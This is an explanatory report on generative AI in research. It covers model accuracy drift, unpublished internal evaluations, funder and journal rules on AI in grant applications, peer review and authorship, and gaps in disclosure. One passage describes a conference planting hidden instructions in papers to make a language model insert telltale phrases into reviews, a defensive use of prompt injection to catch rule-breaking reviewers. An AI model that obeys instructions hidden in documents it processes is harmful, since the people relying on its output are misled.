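A generative AI model's accuracy can change substantially for reasons a researcher might not expect. In March and June 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. Its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent between the two tests, although the product still had the same name. That year Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting could move one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024 Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on the same questions, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable, and accuracy still varied by up to 15 per cent between runs.

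These effects can change the conclusions of a study. In 2025 Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, and used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and small models for about half. Errors were less common when the true effect was large.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying several prompts and reporting the most striking result. If two groups do not really differ, a standard test will still find a difference 5 per cent of the time. Trying ten prompts could raise that chance to as much as 40 per cent (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 10), though the true figure would be lower because the prompts would make many of the same mistakes. The hospital team can avoid the problem by choosing its prompt on the 100 practice notes and writing down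 its analysis plan before it codes the rest.

Newer models probably vary less, but a coding team can easily measure the variation by running the 400 hand-coded notes through two reworded prompts and a second model, then reporting the range. If the estimate stays near 30 per cent, another hospital has good reason to expect a similar answer from a different system. If it ranges from 22 to 38 per cent, preserving the model would only let others reproduce an unreliable result. Keeping the model lets others check the team's work, but a stable result across systems is better evidence that the finding is true.

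### What insiders can study and what stays unpublished

Hospital staff can compare an AI scribe's draft with the recording, the signed note and what later happened to the patient. Banks know how often loan officers overrule a recommendation and whether the borrowers repaid. Universities can link essays to exam results and misconduct cases. Outsiders usually can't see any of these records, which is why so much of the research on checking AI output uses invented cases or past files. Only insiders can plant test errors in their colleagues' real work queues.

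Outside researchers can compare several institutions, and no employer can veto their papers. Some of the most useful studies combine these advantages with an insider's access to records. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis warning system made by Epic, the medical records company, on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the findings. Other hospitals could read them because the university hospital had both the records and researchers who were free to publish.

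A company that got the same result internally might cancel the contract, and its competitors would not hear about the fault. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish performance tests. Findings are most likely to stay unpublished if examiners criticised them, or if they embarrass a supplier or expose the institution to lawsuits. Nobody knows how many findings stay unpublished, because no public register lists internal tests of AI tools.

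Such a gap is rarely measured, but it can be in drug research because companies had to register their trials with the FDA. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published papers. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials the FDA considered positive, but only three of the other 36 had been published with their disappointing results clearly reported. Published studies of AI in hospitals, banks and universities may well give a similarly flattering picture.

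An institution can reduce the problem before a study begins by registering the protocol publicly and agreeing with the supplier that the team may publish whatever it finds, after a short review limited to patient information and trade secrets. A bank cannot promise to publish examiners' findings, but it could give anonymised error counts to a shared body, much as hospitals can already report AI errors to ECRI.

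## Rules on AI in grant applications, peer review and publication

The hospital team that wants to code 5,000 clinic notes needs a grant and, later, a journal to publish its results. Funders have different rules on using chatbots to draft part of an application, so the team's leader could break one funder's rules by doing something another openly accepts.

### Writing the application

NIH has one of the strictest rules. For applications due on or after 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) does not consider an application or section that AI has "substantially developed" to be the applicant's original idea. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can disallow costs, withhold future awards, end the grant or refer the case for a misconduct investigation. NIH generally makes its grants to institutions, so a hospital would lose money along with its researcher.

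NIH has not said how much AI use counts as substantial. In a reminder to researchers, NIH (2026) accepted AI help with "limited aspects" of an application and advised using it to polish text only as funders and institutions allow. An applicant who writes three pages and has a chatbot tighten the English is probably within the rules, but one who has the chatbot write the pages from her notes and then edits them probably is not, although the two versions might look much the same.

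NIH also limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, because AI tools had let some submit more than 40 in a single round. Training and conference grants are exempt. The cap stops extreme cases, but few researchers had exceeded it, so it could do little to reduce the total number of applications. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), by September, before the small business deadlines, more than 35,000 applications were already under review for January 2027. The previous record was 33,640. NIH panels now discuss about a third of applications instead of the usual half.

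Other large funders are more permissive. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, encourages applicants to state how they used generative AI and holds them responsible for the result, according to its *Notice to Research Community* (2023). Since December 2025, NSF's definition of research misconduct has explicitly covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism through AI tools, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*.

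In *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, distinguishes substantive from minimal use. It expects applicants to declare substantive use, such as developing hypotheses or generating an abstract, but not minimal use, such as translating text, improving the English or reducing the word count. It promises that a declaration will not affect the assessment, and tells assessors not to speculate about AI use. Applicants may not generate a whole section "without human involvement".

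The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in the EU, accepts that researchers use AI, as they use help from colleagues, to generate ideas or revise text. The author remains fully responsible (ERC, 2023, last updated March 2026).

| Funder | AI in the application | Disclosure by applicants | AI use by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Limited help; no section that AI substantially developed | Advised | None for analysing applications or writing critiques, except some accessibility tools |
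| NSF | Allowed | Encouraged | No uploading to tools NSF has not approved |
| UKRI | Allowed, with human involvement in every section | Expected for substantive use | Only to refine the language of a review |
| ERC | Allowed | Part of the author's ordinary duty to acknowledge help | Polishing language and searching for background, but no summaries, assessments or drafts |

If the hospital team's leader revised an abstract that a chatbot had drafted, she could declare this to UKRI without penalty, but NIH could treat the abstract as a section that AI had substantially developed. A team that applies to several funders should therefore follow the strictest funder's rules.

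### More applications, and more alike

Grant applications have risen since ChatGPT appeared. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that twelve funders in six countries received 17 per cent more applications in 2024 than in 2022, and 57 per cent more in 2025. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, say it is not yet possible to tell how much of the increase AI caused.

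The ERC's grants for early-career researchers show why. The latest round drew 7,710 applications, 60 per cent more than the year before, for 373 grants instead of 421, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). The success rate fell from about 8.8 to 4.8 per cent. It would have been about 7.8 per cent with the previous year's number of applications, so the cut in grants accounts for only a quarter of the fall. But the ERC had also extended eligibility from seven to ten years after the doctorate, and it cannot tell how much of the new text was written by AI. Wider eligibility does not explain all the extra applications, since applications for the ERC's grants to established researchers rose 37 per cent between 2024 and 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports.

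The evidence on how AI affects proposals is better. Researchers at Northwestern University examined 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 NSF and NIH awards from 2021 to 2025. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that the use of language models was associated with more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects. Yet NIH proposals with more AI involvement were more likely to win funding, according to Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants*. This may be because stronger applicants adopted AI sooner. If the link is causal, NIH's reviewers were favouring the kind of writing that NIH has since restricted.

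Rees and Wilsdon call bans like NIH's "impossible to enforce" in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). NIH says it uses detection software, but such software cannot tell an AI-drafted section from one that AI has heavily edited. Rees and Wilsdon propose that funders give more weight to researchers' records and less to written proposals, and use AI to help compare candidates. A polished proposal would then count for less, but established researchers would have an advantage over newcomers with good ideas.

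Since October 2026 UKRI has been introducing measures that do not depend on detecting AI, including interviews for higher-risk awards, early rejection of proposals by its own staff and wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. It also plans to run AI on past applications and compare the results with the decisions people made.

### Why reviewers may not upload a proposal or manuscript

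A reviewer who pastes a proposal into a public chatbot gives unpublished ideas to a company that has no agreement with the applicant or the funder. NSF treats anything reviewers upload to outside tools as entering the public domain. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) also bases its ban on confidentiality and requires reviewers to certify that they will comply.

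The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) sets a principle of "non-delegation" that applies even to secure tools. A reviewer may not have AI summarise a proposal, even with a model on her own computer, because the ERC wants her to judge the proposal itself. She also may not have AI draft a review that she then rewrites, or ask it what her review has missed. She may use a secure tool to expand her own bullet points into paragraphs, provided the tool adds no new judgements.

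The ERC lets a reviewer upload a proposal to her university's AI system if the contract rules out the provider storing the proposal, training AI on it or allowing unauthorised access. This permission is of little use, since she may not use the system to understand or evaluate the proposal. An institution's licence also covers only material the institution is entitled to share, so a hospital can let its staff put hospital documents into an approved chatbot, but not another team's manuscript.

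Funders may relax their position. The German funder DFG is considering guidance on how reviewers could use AI safely, according to DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026). Meanwhile, the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, has opened an inquiry after a company alleged that evaluators' use of outside AI tools made the assessment of its proposal unfair (The Brussels Times, *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation*, 2026). She has asked whether evaluators must disclose such use.

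Journals also restrict how peer reviewers use AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of journals follow, tells reviewers to ask the journal's permission before using AI and not to upload manuscripts where confidentiality is uncertain. *Science* bars reviewers from using AI to write reviews. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, asks reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools and to declare any AI support.

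Many reviewers use AI anyway. In 2024 Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. They found no clear rise in AI-modified text in reviews for the *Nature* journals. For ICLR 2026, another AI conference, the detection company Pangram classified 21 per cent of about 76,000 reviews as fully AI-generated. Pangram benefits from such findings, but 21 per cent is far above the false-positive rates found in independent tests of its software.

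In late 2023 the American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes ten journals, barred peer reviewers from using language models. The share of reviews with detectable AI text then fell by half, but it more than doubled within months and was about 5 per cent for 2024 as a whole.

Bans work better when organisers can test for violations. ICML, also a machine-learning conference, had some of its 2026 reviewers agree not to use language models, and hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into a review. The organisers then rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had broken the agreement. This method catches only reviewers who give a model the whole file and do not read its answer carefully, but they are the ones who have delegated the most work to the model.

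### Authorship, disclosure and images

When the hospital team submits its article, it cannot list a chatbot as an author. The ICMJE rules this out because an author must answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work, which software cannot do. Elsevier, Springer Nature and *Science* take the same position.

The ICMJE asks authors to disclose AI use both in the cover letter and in the article. It wants help with writing disclosed in the acknowledgements, and help with data, analysis or figures in the methods section. The team would name in its methods section the model that coded its notes, and in the acknowledgements the chatbot that redrafted its introduction. Elsevier and Springer Nature do not require authors to declare basic corrections of grammar and spelling. *Science* asks for more detail than most journals, including the full prompt and the version of the tool.

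Publishers are stricter about images, because a generated picture can pass for evidence. Elsevier does not let authors create or alter images with generative AI unless this is part of the research method. Springer Nature bars AI-generated images with some exceptions, and *Science* requires an editor's permission to use them. NIH warns that altering images with AI without full disclosure may count as falsifying data, and that presenting invented references as real may count as fabrication.

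Disclosing the use of AI does not guarantee that anyone checks its output. In February 2024 a Frontiers journal published a review article containing an AI-generated picture of a rat with impossible anatomy and meaningless labels. The authors had stated that they used the image generator Midjourney. The journal retracted the article within days, after readers ridiculed it.

### Disclosed and detected use

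Far fewer authors disclose using AI than use it. At the cancer association, Pangram's detector found AI text in 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024, but fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed AI use when the submission form required it. BMJ Group asked authors whether they had used AI in some 25,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals the same year, and 5.7 per cent said they had.

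Disclosure is rarer still in published articles. He and Bu searched 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about one in a thousand, explicitly disclosed AI use. About 70 per cent of the journals they studied had an AI policy, and AI writing grew as fast in those journals as in those without one. Kobak and colleagues estimated from sudden changes in vocabulary that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

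Part of this gap may come from authors who used AI only to correct their grammar. They often have nothing to declare, but a detector may still flag their abstracts, as Karr's tests on AI-polished abstracts showed. Nobody knows how large that part is. Even if only one in ten authors in Kobak's estimate had used AI enough to need a declaration, disclosures would still be less than a tenth of the number due.

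### Advice for researchers

The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024, say that researchers should report the AI tools they used "substantially". Using AI to review literature, develop hypotheses or interpret data can count as substantial, while basic help with writing does not. Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024) reports that the guidelines also advise researchers not to use AI substantially in work that could affect others, such as peer review. Research organisations should, where possible, provide tools that they host or control themselves. The guidelines are not binding. When they appeared, Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, said that a ban on using AI to write proposals would be "unpoliceable".

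Academics have published frameworks of their own. *Navigating Ethical Challenges in Generative AI-Enhanced Research* (Eacersall, Pretorius and colleagues, 2024) offers seven principles under the acronym ETHICAL. Researchers should read the relevant policies, consider the effects on society, learn how the tools work, declare their use, question what they produce, choose secure versions and check the terms they accept. The lead author derived the principles from using several AI tools on a real project, and fourteen co-authors helped develop them. Nobody tested whether researchers who follow the principles make fewer mistakes. The advice to read policies in order, from international guidelines to the employer's own, is useful, but it does not settle what to do when two conflict.

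### When the employer will not release the prompts

If the hospital team sends its article to a journal that asks for full prompts, the team can publish only the template, along with the coding rules and a few invented notes that show how the prompt works. Readers can then see what the team asked the model to do, but they can't check its answers on the real notes.

A researcher at a bank may be able to share less, because her prompt might contain lending criteria the bank wants to keep from competitors, or licensed data that she may not pass on. Many journals accept a statement explaining why the data are unavailable. The American Economic Association, which publishes leading economics journals, lets authors request an exemption for data they cannot share but still expects their code and an account of how others could seek access. Outsiders can sometimes check the work without receiving the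 data. In France, a certification service called cascad reruns researchers' code on confidential data in the secure system where the data are held, and reports whether the results match.

These arrangements take months, so the researcher should ask her employer what it will release before she chooses a journal. If it refuses, she can look for a journal that accepts a summary of the prompt, or rerun the analysis on public data. Leaving the AI step out of the methods section would be misleading, and possibly misconduct if the result depends on that step.

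Disclosing AI use can also reveal that an author broke her employer's rules. If she polished the article in a personal chatbot that the bank forbids, an honest statement would make the breach public, so she has a strong reason not to disclose it. An employer that wants honest disclosures from its researchers should give them an approved writing tool and promise not to search published articles for breaches.

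### Is mandatory disclosure worth keeping?

Critics argue that journals and funders cannot enforce disclosure, so it burdens only the honest. The figures above support the first claim, and a 2025 study by Schilke and Reimann supports the second. In its 13 experiments, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. A reviewer may likewise mark down an article after reading that a chatbot helped with the introduction.

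Funders have tried to remove the penalty for disclosing AI use. UKRI promises that disclosure will not lower an applicant's score, as does SBRI Healthcare in *Acceptable use of AI in an SBRI Application Process* (2026). Wellcome, a large British medical charity, makes declaration compulsory, with some exceptions, in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*. A promise cannot stop assessors from being influenced by a declaration they have read. Funders could prevent this by collecting declarations on a separate form that assessors never see, which would also give funders better data on how applicants use AI.

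The case for disclosing AI use is much stronger for methods than for prose. Readers cannot judge a count of penicillin reactions without knowing that a model did the coding, which version it was and how often clinicians agreed with it. The hospital team's model version and prompt template therefore belong in the article whatever the journal's policy, and the team's saved prompts and outputs let an investigator check the disclosure later. A redrafted paragraph usually has no such record, and readers can judge it on the page. Disclosing that a chatbot tidied the introduction would tell them almost nothing, so journals would lose little by making disclosure of writing help voluntary and spending the effort on errors they can verify, such as references that do not exist.
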